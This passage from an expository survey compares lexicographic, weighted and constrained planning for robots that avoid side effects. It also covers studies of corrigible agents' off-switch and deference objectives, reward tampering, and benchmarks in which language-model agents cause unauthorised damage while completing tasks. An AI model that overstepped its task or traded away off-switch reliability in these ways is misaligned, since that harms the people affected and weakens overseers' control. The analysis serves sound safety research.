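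The estimate is minimal because every harm-free policy uses only the actions that remain after step 2. No such policy can do better than V̂(s₀), so a slack of δ allows the best of them, and any smaller slack excludes them all. The proof holds only if the agent knows which actions cause harm and the planner solves both problems exactly.

The proof also treats slack as a limit on the whole policy's loss, but Saisubramanian and colleagues use the pruning rule of Wray and colleagues, which lets each action lose only (1 − γ)δ. That rule would discard route C at the fork, even though the estimated slack is exactly enough for C. To use the estimate as intended, the planner has to apply the slack to complete policies or loosen the limit on each action.

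Suppose a harm-free route exists and the user accepts the estimate of the slack it needs. The agent then takes the quickest such route, because among policies with equal harm it chooses the one that is best for the task. A harm-first planner with no slack would do the same. The two orderings lead to different behavior only if the user finds the estimate too high or it is infinite. The user then chooses the slack, and the agent completes the task with as little harm as that slack permits.

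Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that the planner will use up all its slack for even a tiny reduction in harm. Within the slack, it effectively puts harm avoidance first and uses task reward only to break ties. In their example, a slack of half the optimal task value avoids the side effect completely, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. The planner gives up the extra quarter to avoid that penalty, and it would do the same to avoid a penalty of 0.03.

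They suggest showing the user solutions for several amounts of slack instead of just one. The rug's owner would then see that two extra steps reduce the penalty from 10 to 8, and that four more remove it.

### The slack experiments

The tests used simulated box-pushing and driving, with five 15×15 grids for each. In box-pushing, every action cost 1, and the grids differed in where the box started and where the harmful surfaces lay. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes the driving problem as a version of "puddle world". Each move cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Crossing a puddle at high speed splashed water, which carried a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 otherwise. The harmful surfaces in box-pushing carried the same two penalties. The discount factor was 0.95, and the results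 are averages over 100 trials.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of slack by giving the planner between 40 and 100 per cent of the estimated slack on problems with avoidable harm. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack increased, while the task cost changed very little. According to *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, some agents could not make use of more slack because they had learned the penalty from feedback that was too limited. For most of the problems, the estimated slack was within 15 per cent of the expected task cost.

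Avoiding harm therefore added little to a plan's cost on these grids, partly because of how the problems were set up. The car can avoid every splash by slowing down, which adds 1 to the cost for each puddle. A trip from corner to corner takes 28 moves, so slowing down for four puddles adds about 14 per cent to its undiscounted cost. A map on which the only dry road was ten times as long would have tested the task-first argument better, because the user would have had to choose between a long delay and damage.

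The results also suggest that the planner did not use the strict allowance per action. Under that rule, slowing down once, at an extra cost of 1, would need a slack of 1/0.05 = 20. The discounted cost of a trip at high speed cannot exceed 20, so a slack of 15 per cent is at most 3. The planner could therefore not have slowed down at any puddle under the strict rule, and varying the slack should have made almost no difference.

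When harm is unavoidable, the algorithm returns an infinite slack, so the researchers set the slack at 15 per cent of the expected task cost. They tested this on box-pushing grids where every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface. Most kinds of human feedback performed much as they had before, but "strict approval" did worse. In strict approval, a person rejects every harmful action regardless of its severity, so an agent that has to cause some harm never learns that a penalty of 5 is better than a penalty of 10.

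The 2020 paper mentions similar results for driving, but the 2022 paper leaves driving out of this test because the car can always slow down. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that changing the policy may not reduce unavoidable harm by much.

### Does a low rank mean tolerated harm?

Although harm avoidance ranks second, Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user decide how much harm to accept by overriding the estimated slack. A user who wants no avoidable harm can keep the estimate, and one who cares only about speed can set the slack to zero. They argue that separate rewards make this trade-off easier to understand and control, though they admit that choosing the right slack can be hard. In their 2020 survey of the field, they add that users may accept a system as it is once they learn that its side effects are unavoidable.

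Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* reports a user study of attitudes to such trade-offs. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and invited 300 of them to complete two surveys, one about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and the other about a self-driving car that drives fast through potholes and brakes harshly at stop signs. Each survey produced 183 valid responses. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted the system to minimise them as far as possible. They were also generally willing to accept somewhat worse task performance, such as a longer route, and more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner.

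These answers support using slack more clearly than they support task-first ordering, since someone who accepts a longer route to avoid a bumpy ride might be equally happy with a harm-first planner. The harms in the study also fell on the users or their homes, whereas in the driving experiments the user chooses the slack and the harm falls on a pedestrian, who gets wet.

### Changing the surroundings

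Slack cannot prevent the side effect if every route crosses the rug, but a person could move or cover the rug. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) presents a framework for such changes. The 2022 paper treats this approach as a complement to learning from feedback and compares it to Amazon covering skylights to reduce glare and repositioning air-conditioning units in its warehouses so that its robots could work better.

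In this framework, the robot plans only for its task and knows nothing about the side effect. A helper, normally the user, knows about the side effect and has a fixed list of possible changes to the environment. The helper cannot change the robot's start or goal. The two then take turns:

1. The robot plans its task and shows the helper some sample runs.
2. The helper estimates the penalty from these runs and stops if it is within a tolerance δ_D.
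3. Otherwise, the helper picks the change with the highest utility, assuming for the moment that the robot's policy stays the same. If making no change at all scores highest, the process ends.
4. The robot plans again with that change in place. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack δ_A, the helper undoes the change and tries another.

The utility of a change is the penalty it removes minus what it costs:

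U = (penalty before − penalty after) − cost of the change

In the box-pushing tests, crossing the rug had a penalty of 5. The helper's effort was counted as 0.2 per unit of floor for laying a protective sheet and 0.4 per unit for removing the rug. For a rug that covers 12 units, the sheet has a utility of 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 and removal has a utility of 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, so the helper lays the sheet. The subtraction works only if the penalty and the effort are in the same units, which Saisubramanian and colleagues assume. Their framework therefore needs a common scale for harm and the helper's effort, though not for task and harm.

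The procedure keeps the best arrangement it finds, so it never ends with more estimated harm than it started with, and the robot's task loss stays within δ_A. It may still fail to bring the harm within the helper's tolerance, either because no change on the list is good enough or because the burden of making the good ones outweighs the harm they prevent. A sheet also has the advantage of leaving the robot's path unaffected, so the robot can keep its policy and needs no slack, whereas blocking off the rug could force a longer route.

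The helper in the box-pushing tests could choose from 24 changes, and both δ_A and δ_D were zero. After seeing at most five sample runs, it found a change that eliminated the side effect without altering the robot's policy. The driving tests replaced puddles with potholes on a 25×15 grid and allowed a task loss of 25 per cent. A helper that could try every change eliminated the harm after ten runs, while one with a shortlist of four only reduced it.

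Where shaping works, it is a good answer to the objection about tolerated harm, because it removes the side effect, possibly with no loss in task performance. But someone has to watch the robot and have the authority and skill to alter its surroundings. A homeowner can cover a rug, for example, but a driver usually cannot fill potholes in a public road. Permanent changes may also create new side effects or get in the way of other agents.

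### Teams of robots and recent tests

Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) later applied task-first ordering to harms that robots cause only together, in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*. In their example, four robots push boxes in separate rooms, and some floors produce loud noise when robots in adjacent rooms cross them at the same time. Each robot has its own slack and coordinates only with the neighbours involved. The researchers repeat the earlier reasons for ranking the task first and add that tuning weights scales poorly to many agents. In two simulated domains, robots that coordinated caused less harm than robots that did not.

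*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* tests task-first planning on two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots, making deliveries in a space where they could not avoid all harm. A central monitor measures the joint penalty and assigns more of the blame to a robot that could have done more to reduce it. Each robot then replans, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second. Replanning reduced the share of harmful states the robots encountered to 10.3 per cent, from 40.3 per cent with policies that ignored side effects. A weighted combination of task reward and penalty did worse than ignoring side effects, at 46.8 per cent, but it also handled blame differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking.

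In simulations with 25 robots, some harm sometimes remained after every robot had replanned. The paper attributes this to putting optimal task completion first, since a robot may have no optimal plan that avoids the harm, and calls it a characteristic of the problem. It also results from the choice of ordering, because robots allowed to give up a little task performance might have avoided some of that harm.

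Other recent work supports ranking objectives but does not settle whether the task or harm avoidance should come first. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian, 2025) presents a planner that computes one solution for a given ranking instead of the full set of possible trade-offs. It had higher success rates than existing methods, especially as the number of objectives grew, though the problem is not specific to side effects. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) finds that no fixed set of weights reliably comes close to the lexicographic optimum, which supports the complaint about tuning. But its planner ranks clearance from obstacles above path length, which is closer to putting harm avoidance first.

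*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) also raises the concern that a planner may reduce side effects without regard to the cost of the plan. It proposes optimising action costs and disruption jointly.

Agents built on language models also complete tasks while causing damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the goal. These agents were not lexicographic planners, so the figures do not test task-first ordering. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls completing a task while causing harm "harmful success" and warns that the completed task may reassure users, so that the damage goes unnoticed. This is a problem for leaving the slack to the user, who cannot set it sensibly for harm that nobody has noticed. Some of the paper's examples, such as corrupted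 data and weakened access controls, may also be too serious for an ordering designed for minor harms such as dirty rugs.

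## The case for putting harm avoidance first

Many people would want harm avoidance ranked first for harms such as corrupted data or weakened access controls, because a task-first planner proceeds even if every plan within its slack causes serious harm.

The argument for putting harm avoidance first begins with the moral claim that no amount of task reward can justify certain harms. Suppose a hospital robot earns 1 point for each delivery, and its designer subtracts 1,000 points for each injured patient. The designer has then decided that 1,001 extra deliveries justify an injury. Raising the penalty to a million points would only increase the number of deliveries required, whereas a strict harm-first ranking would not allow an injury in exchange for any number of deliveries.

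The case for putting harm avoidance first is most persuasive when one person gains from the task and another suffers the harm, as when a car splashes a pedestrian. The car's user can reasonably decide how long the journey may take, but has much less right to decide how often the car may splash strangers.

Ranking harm first also protects people from mistakes in the task reward, just as ranking the task first protects task performance from a badly learned penalty. The limit on harm depends only on the penalty, so a robot that greatly overestimates the value of a delivery still can't use that value to justify an injury. But the penalty has to be correct, because ranking it first doesn't protect patients if the designer left them out of it.

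### Preferences without an exchange rate

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman give the moral claim a mathematical form in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They start from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which deals with choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theory makes four assumptions, or axioms, about a person's preferences:

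- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

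Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This theorem is the formal basis for giving an agent one reward function and telling it to maximise the expected total.

The exchange rate between speed and harm comes from continuity. Suppose the rug's owner prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and either of them to a dirty rug. Continuity requires some probability of dirt at which the owner is indifferent between a certain slow delivery and a gamble between a fast delivery and a dirty rug. If that probability is 5 per cent, the loss from getting a dirty rug instead of a slow delivery is 19 times the gain from getting a fast delivery instead of a slow one. An owner who would refuse the gamble at every probability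 of dirt above zero violates continuity.

In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without this axiom, preferences that satisfy the other three correspond to a list of utilities in a fixed order of priority. To compare two lotteries, one calculates the expected value of each utility and compares the resulting lists lexicographically. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* later gave a simpler derivation and covered the case of a finite list.

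Hausner's theorem strengthens the moral case for ranking. A designer who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence, but refuses to set an exchange rate between harm and reward, must use a lexicographic order. Constrained MDPs are not an alternative for this designer, because they violate independence as well as continuity.

The theorem supports only a strict order, however, because slack can break transitivity. A harm-first planner with a slack of 8 penalty points, choosing between two routes at a time, picks A over B because A is faster and only 2 points worse. It picks B over C because B is faster and only 8 points worse. But it picks C over A because A is 10 points worse, which exceeds the slack. A designer who adds slack to make harm-first planning more practical therefore cannot use the theorem to justify the planner.

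### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many utilities the list contains and what belongs at the top. Shakerinava and colleagues settle both questions for one kind of preference. They introduce an unsafe outcome, o†, and assume that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. For all safe lotteries p and q, and every probability ε above zero,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q

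where ≺ means "is worse than". They call this axiom Safety First. It applies however good p is, however poor q is and however small ε is.

To see why the axiom violates continuity, take two safe lotteries, p and q, with p better than q. Both are better than o†, so continuity would require some mixture of p and o† to be exactly as good as q. But every mixture that gives o† a positive probability is worse than q, and the only other mixture is p itself, which is better than q. So no mixture is exactly as good as q.

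Safety First applies only when comparing a risky lottery with a safe one, but independence extends it to every difference in risk. Suppose plan X has a 1 per cent chance of the unsafe outcome and plan Y has a 2 per cent chance. Both plans share a 1 per cent chance of harm, which can't affect the comparison, by independence. In the remaining 99 per cent of cases, X is certainly safe and Y has about a 1.01 per cent chance of harm, so X is better by Safety First. The agent therefore always prefers the plan with the lower probability of harm, and considers task reward only when those probabilities are equal.

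Preferences of this kind need exactly two utilities. A safe outcome o gets (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary task utility, and an unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). If a lottery is safe with probability α, its expected utilities are

(α − 1, α × expected u′ given safety)

The left number is the negative of the probability of harm, and the right number is the expected task utility, counting unsafe outcomes as zero.

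A similar theorem existed for single choices. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* covers preferences that are continuous within one group of outcomes but incommensurable with those outside it. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly, with the added assumption that past events do not change preferences about the future. If a safe event e with reward r(e) comes before a future τ, and does not end the run, the two utilities become

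u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)

Here γ(e) acts as a discount factor, and 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. The agent multiplies the reward for e by that probability, so a reward of 10 followed by a 10 per cent chance of harm counts as 9. An unsafe event ends the run and cancels everything the agent earned before it, so the agent can't collect a large reward first and ignore the later harm.

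They also prove that a ranked MDP with finitely many states, like an ordinary MDP, has a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and is optimal from every starting state. The proof assumes that every objective is discounted, but the probability of harm in the Safety First reward is not discounted, so the theorem as stated does not cover the case that motivates the paper. When the number of steps is fixed, Li and Sun's method of working backwards still finds an optimal policy.

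### Giving up reward in one state and taking it in another

The example has a fixed length of four steps. The agent moves between neighbouring coloured states, and each time it leaves a green, red or blue state, the unsafe outcome occurs with probability 0.1. Grey states are safe to leave and give various rewards. A plan that leaves risky states n times therefore remains safe with probability 0.9ⁿ.

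From the green state, the high rewards are on the right, but going left is safer. For instance, if the plan on the left includes one risky departure and the plan on the right includes two, their probabilities of safety are 0.9 and 0.81. Neither direction is free of risk, but the agent goes left, and would do so even if the rewards on the right were a thousand times larger. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the higher reward. These decisions depend on both the probability of safety and the expected reward, and a single total could not reproduce them for every possible size of reward.

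The example works because the two plans from the red state are exactly equal in risk. If going left had been safer by one in a million, the agent would have gone left there too. This sensitivity to tiny differences in risk can also stop an agent from acting at all.

The two-part reward also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If a dirty rug counts as unsafe, routes A and B both score (−1, 0). With C blocked and delivery compulsory, the robot would be indifferent between them, although A does more damage and B takes longer. The designer can distinguish them with penalties of 10 and 8, which Hausner's theorem allows. But the planner then compares harms by their expected total, so the designer still has to decide how many small harms equal a large one, even though the ranking removes the need to weigh harm against reward.

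Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the method suits only objectives that people would refuse to trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They propose using it to control AI systems, for example to keep a system inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't affect the outside world. Here the designer has at least identified the harm and decided that avoiding it takes priority over everything else the system might do.

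### Delivery, then harm, then speed

A dirty rug is a lesser harm. If every route crosses the rug, its owner may well still want the box delivered, but a strict harm-first planner would not deliver it.

A three-level order avoids this. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then minimises the penalty for harm, and uses speed only to break the remaining ties. The table compares this order with the two simpler ones on the three routes, with no slack in any of the orders.

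| Situation | Speed, then penalty | Penalty, then speed | Delivery, then penalty, then speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | A | C | C |
| C takes 40 steps | A | C | C |
| C blocked | A | No delivery | B |
| Only A open | A | No delivery | A |

The three-level planner behaves like the harm-first planner when a clean route exists, and otherwise delivers the box with as little harm as it can. It sets no limit on delay, but an owner who objects to long delays can make a deadline part of the goal. If the goal is delivery within 20 steps, a 40-step route C no longer achieves it, and the planner takes B.

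The planner in Klassen and colleagues' oil-leaking truck example used the top two levels of this order, since plans had to reach the factory and were then penalised only for side effects. Shan and Englot's robot planner uses all three levels. It compares only paths that reach the goal, ranks exposure to a threat above distance, and uses distance to break ties. In their example, a robot must travel from point 1 to point 6 while a hostile observer watches part of the area. The direct path runs through the observer's view. Two detours, 1–2–4–5–6 and 1–2–3–5–6, are less exposed than the direct path and equally exposed to each other, so the planner picks the shorter one.

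Every path in that illustration is certain to reach the goal. When actions can fail, the probability of success has to become an objective in its own right. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied planning problems with dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. If no policy can avoid them for certain and a dead end has infinite cost, every policy has infinite expected cost, and comparing costs is useless. Kolobov and colleagues therefore rank the probability of reaching the goal first and expected cost second. Their algorithm has two stages:

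1. Compute P*(s), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state s.
2. Remove the dead ends and keep only the actions that achieve P*. Replace each transition probability T(s, a, s′) with T(s, a, s′) P*(s′)/P*(s), and minimise expected cost in the problem that remains.

The adjusted probabilities describe how the world behaves in runs that eventually succeed, so the cost in stage 2 is the average cost of a successful run.

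A designer can't simply replace this cost with a side-effect penalty, because a robot that waits forever incurs no penalty. If C is blocked and the robot can wait at the fork, waiting doesn't reduce its chance of delivering the box later, so stage 1 keeps that action and stage 2 can choose a policy that never delivers. The linear program for complete policies avoids this problem if it requires the robot to actually arrive with the highest achievable probability.

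Averaging over successful runs is also unsuitable for harm, because it leaves out damage done in runs that fail. Suppose two routes each succeed nine times in ten. On the first, successful runs do no damage, but in failed runs the robot topples over and ruins a carpet, with a penalty of 50. On the second, successful runs have a penalty of 1 and failed runs have none. Kolobov and colleagues' criterion would select the first route, since its average penalty over successful runs is 0. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative called Minimum Cost Given Maximum Probability, which also puts success first but counts the costs of a failed run until the goal becomes impossible to reach. The expected penalty is then 5 for the first route and 0.9 for the second, so the planner takes the second.

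Kolobov and colleagues illustrate their ranking with an expedition to climb Mount Everest, where the dead ends are fatal accidents. They treat maximising the chance of reaching the summit as equivalent to minimising the chance of a death, but this holds only if the climbers have to attempt the climb. Nobody dies on the mountain if the party stays at base camp, yet a planner that puts the summit first would still send them up. The three-level order therefore suits harms that people would accept to finish the task, but the penalty has to come first for harms that ought to stop the task.

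Kolobov and colleagues also proved that in any given problem, a sufficiently large finite penalty for dead ends produces the same optimal policies as their ranking. They know of no principled way to choose the penalty, and if it is too small, a policy that fails half the time can look as good as one that always succeeds. But on 21 benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 that they chose by inspection gave the right policies every time, and the planner ran at least ten times faster than with the ranking.

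### Safety objectives for an agent that accepts shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also uses large weights to produce a ranking. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five objectives, in descending order of priority:

1. Deference: it waits for human approval before acting.
2. Switch access: it keeps its off switch working.
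3. Truthfulness: it makes no false statements.
4. Low impact: it avoids changes that would affect a range of other goals.
5. Task reward, which must lie between −B and B.

The low-impact objective builds on a method called attainable utility preservation. This method measures how much the agent's action changes the expected value of a set of auxiliary goals, such as preserving the power supply, and penalises the average change. The designer doesn't have to list every possible side effect, but each one that matters must change the expected value of at least one auxiliary goal.

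Nayebi describes the combination as lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) α₅

The proof requires c to be the smallest nonzero impact that the measure can register. The last condition puts low impact above the task. Avoiding the smallest impact gains the agent cα₄, and the most it can lose on the task by doing so is 2Bα₅. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, the weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If impacts could be arbitrarily small, or if the task reward had no limit, no finite weight would be large enough.

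These weights do not rank every pair of outcomes in the stated order. Reducing switch access by 0.1 lowers the agent's score by 20.3 points, while the largest possible impact lowers it by 201. If the agent had to choose between the two, it would accept a less reliable off switch to avoid the impact, even though switch access ranks higher.

That conflict does not arise in the setting of Nayebi's main theorem. The theorem concerns a single-round game in which the agent can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Waiting leaves the switch intact, and the proof assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message that has no impact. All four safety objectives can therefore reach their highest values together. The theorem shows that every optimal policy achieves this and pursues task reward only within that limit. This establishes that safety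 takes priority over the task when harm is avoidable, but the theorem does not cover cases where the agent must choose between, say, telling a lie and causing damage.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment in a class where the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward. The weighted sum is a single reward, so the agent's good behavior in the game must come from what the added terms measure and from the absence of a tampering action, rather than from keeping the objectives separate.

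For tasks with several rounds, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact. To rule out the possibility that an unsafe move now leads to higher rewards later, the proof requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total reward possible in one round. For low impact, the margin is cα₄ − 2Bα₅, the least the agent can gain by avoiding an impact.

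Nayebi notes that when γ is 0.5 or more, raising the top weight can't satisfy the requirement, and suggests clipping the rewards to tighten the estimate. The low-impact margin is even more restrictive because it is always less than α₄, while the conditions on the weights make M more than 4.5 times α₄. The requirement can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, when a reward two steps away is worth less than a hundredth of the same reward now. The paper does not state this limit on γ, but it follows from the paper's conditions. An agent with the more usual γ of 0.95 might still behave safely over many rounds, but the theorem does not show that it would.

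Even in a single round, deference protects people only if the person giving approval recognises the harm. Nayebi gives an example in which carrying out the task is always worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human overseer approves every request. The agent waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its off switch working, then carries out the task, which leaves people worse off than if it had shut down. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer turns the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown on the information available.

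## The case for weights or constraints instead of a ranking

Nayebi's safety weights and Kolobov and colleagues' penalty of 500 both produce ranked behavior from an ordinary sum. A designer may therefore not need a ranking, and can use any of the many methods that solve MDPs with a single reward.

With a weight, the designer must also decide how much delay an avoided harm is worth. Few owners would accept an hour's delay to keep one speck of dirt off a rug, or a ruined rug to save a second. A single weight can fit both preferences, but a strict ranking violates one of them whichever objective comes first. Wray and colleagues concede that a strict order can be too rigid, for example when a minimal risk would greatly reduce costs. They added slack for this reason, but a weight can also address the problem.

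### How large the weight has to be

In a finite MDP with two objectives in one fixed order and no slack, a planner that maximises WV₁ + V₂ always reaches a lexicographic optimum if W, the weight on the first objective, is large enough. The proof relies on a finite MDP having finitely many deterministic policies, at most |A|^|S|.

1. Fix a start state. Let g be the gap between the best value of V₁ and the next best value that any deterministic policy achieves. With finitely many policies, g is greater than zero. (If all policies tie on V₁, any positive weight will do.)
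2. Let D be the largest difference in V₂ between any two of these policies.
3. Compared with the lexicographic optimum, a policy that falls short on V₁ loses at least Wg on the first term and gains at most D on the second. If W is greater than D/g, it has the lower total.
4. The remaining policies all have the same V₁, so the sum ranks them by V₂ alone.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the planner can ignore policies that randomise. To cover every start state, the planner can use the largest weight W that any of them requires. With three objectives, the designer can combine the lower two in this way, then weight the top one against their sum.

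Suppose harm avoidance ranks first in the three-route example and the planner minimises steps plus w times the penalty. The cleanest route, C, has a penalty 8 points lower than the next cleanest, and the step counts differ by at most 6, so the planner will choose C for any w above 6/8 = 0.75. This bound is slightly higher than necessary, since any w above 0.6 is enough.

The required weight depends on the surroundings. If furniture lengthens route C to 40 steps, C beats B only when w exceeds (40 − 12)/8 = 3.5. A robot with a weight of 1 would go back to driving over the rug, while a harm-first planner would still take C without adjustment. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. A ranking's advantage over a large weight is that the designer can specify the ranking before knowing the environment.

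The result also requires a finite set of policies. Suppose the robot can cut any distance x across the edge of the rug, which saves x steps and does x² points of damage. A harm-first planner chooses x = 0. A planner that gives damage a weight w minimises wx² − x and chooses x = 1/(2w), so doubling the weight halves the distance, but no finite weight reduces it to zero. This may partly explain why *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* found no fixed weights that reliably came close to the lexicographic optimum, since its robots move through continuous space.

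### Computing a weight for ethical behavior

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, use the same kind of argument to design rewards for learning agents. Their agent has a reward R₀ for its own goal, a reward R_N that penalises breaking norms, and a reward R_E for praiseworthy acts. They combine these into a single reward:

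R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

They call a policy ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on both R_N and R_E, and they assume that at least one such policy exists, so they don't have to rank the two ethical rewards against each other. They then prove that some weight w makes every optimal policy ethical and, among ethical policies, best for the agent's own goal. For each unethical deterministic policy that is optimal at some weight, a high enough weight makes it worse than an ethical one, so the largest of these weights rules out all the unethical policies.

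Their algorithm finds the policies that are best at some value of w, picks out the ethical ones, and calculates the weight above which these win. They illustrate it with the Public Civility Game, which they compare to an earlier test environment for irreversible side effects. Two agents walk to their destinations, and a piece of garbage blocks the path of one. That agent receives 20 at its destination and −1 elsewhere. It also gets 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and −10 for throwing it at the other agent. Three policies are best at some weight:

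| Behavior | Own goal | Norms | Praiseworthy acts | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The agent gives up 2.4 points of its own value by sparing the other agent and avoids a penalty of 10, so the first boundary is 2.4/10, or 0.24. An agent that learned by trial and error with the designed reward took the garbage to the bin on the way to its destination.

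If the designer multiplied the agent's own rewards by ten, the required weight would rise from 0.7 to 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite this sensitivity to scale as a known objection to weighted sums, and their algorithm addresses it by calculating the weight for each problem. But the calculation requires a model of the environment and takes longer than solving an ordinary MDP, because the planner has to find several policies instead of one.

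The weight needed can also depend on which states the agent might start from. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports the minimum weight for a simulated agent that may have to rescue drowning people on the way to its goal. A weight of 0.53 was enough for the agent to behave ethically from its usual start state, but behaving ethically from every state required a weight of 3.56. The state that required the highest weight was one in which the agent had almost reached its goal and had to turn back for a rescue.

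In this work, the weights implement a ranking rather than replace it. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the series of papers by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assumes a complete order of values in which the agent's own achievement never comes first. Their theorem shows that a designer can get harm-first behavior from a weighted sum. It does not support the further claim that designers ought to trade harm against task reward.

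### A counterexample that uses two orders

Wray and colleagues offer a proof that weights can miss a lexicographic optimum. Their example has four states, two actions (stay and leave) and two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1. In the first pair of states, a planner that maximises the weighted sum stays in s₂ and leaves s₁ if w₁ is below 1/3, and does the opposite if w₁ is above 1/3. The actions tie only at exactly 1/3, where a carefully chosen tie-breaking rule can make the planner stay in both states. The other pair, s₃ and s₄, behaves the same way, except that the tie occurs at w₁ = 2/3.

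The lexicographic policy in their example stays in all four states. No weighted sum can reproduce it, because w₁ would have to equal both 1/3 and 2/3.

The proof is valid, but its example ranks the first reward higher in s₁ and s₃ and the second reward higher in s₂ and s₄, and a single pair of weights cannot put each reward first. If the same order applied in every state, the argument from finitely many policies would hold, and a large enough weight would give the lexicographic optimum. The counterexample therefore matters for a car that changes its priorities when the driver gets tired, but not for a side-effect planner that always uses the same order with no slack.

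### Why no weight selects route B

Slack makes a difference even with a single order, because it can lead a task-first planner to route B, which no weight selects.

Plotting penalty against steps shows why. Route A takes 10 steps with a penalty of 10, and route C takes 16 steps with no penalty. The straight line between them passes through a penalty of 6.67 at 12 steps. Route B takes 12 steps with a penalty of 8, so it lies on the worse side of the line. At w = 0.6, A and C both score 16 and B scores 16.8. A has the best score at any lower weight, and C has the best score at any higher weight. If B's penalty were 6, it would lie on the better side of the line and be the best route for any weight between 0.5 and 0.67.

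A planner that can randomise can also reach points on the line between A and C. If it takes A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, it averages 12 steps and a penalty of 6.67. Over 300 deliveries, this mixture and route B both take about 3,600 steps, but the mixture does about 2,000 points of damage and B does 2,400. A supporter of weights can fairly reply that missing B is no loss, because anyone who judges plans by their averages should prefer the mixture.

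Whether the mixture is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) thinks randomising is too hard to justify to people in many applications, such as self-driving cars or a website that chooses at random what each customer sees. Engineers could reproduce a decision by carefully controlling the pseudorandom numbers, but they would still struggle to explain it or say who was accountable for it.

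These objections are weak for the rug, because the same owner bears all the damage and the robot can follow a fixed schedule, taking A twice and then C once, which gives the same averages without randomness. The objections are much stronger when a car splashes pedestrians. A schedule would still splash some people and spare others for no reason except to keep an average within its limit. If the designer rules out such policies, route B becomes a sensible choice again, and a weighted sum can't select it.

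### Limits on the average harm

Constrained MDPs offer a different alternative to ranking. In symbols, the problem is to

maximise V₀(π, μ) subject to Vᵢ(π, μ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Here μ gives the probability of each start state, Vᵢ(π, μ) is the expected total reward on objective i under policy π, and θᵢ is the bound. A harm penalty is a negative reward, so an expected penalty of at most 5 means a value of at least −5. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is the standard reference, and Szepesvári explains several of its results.

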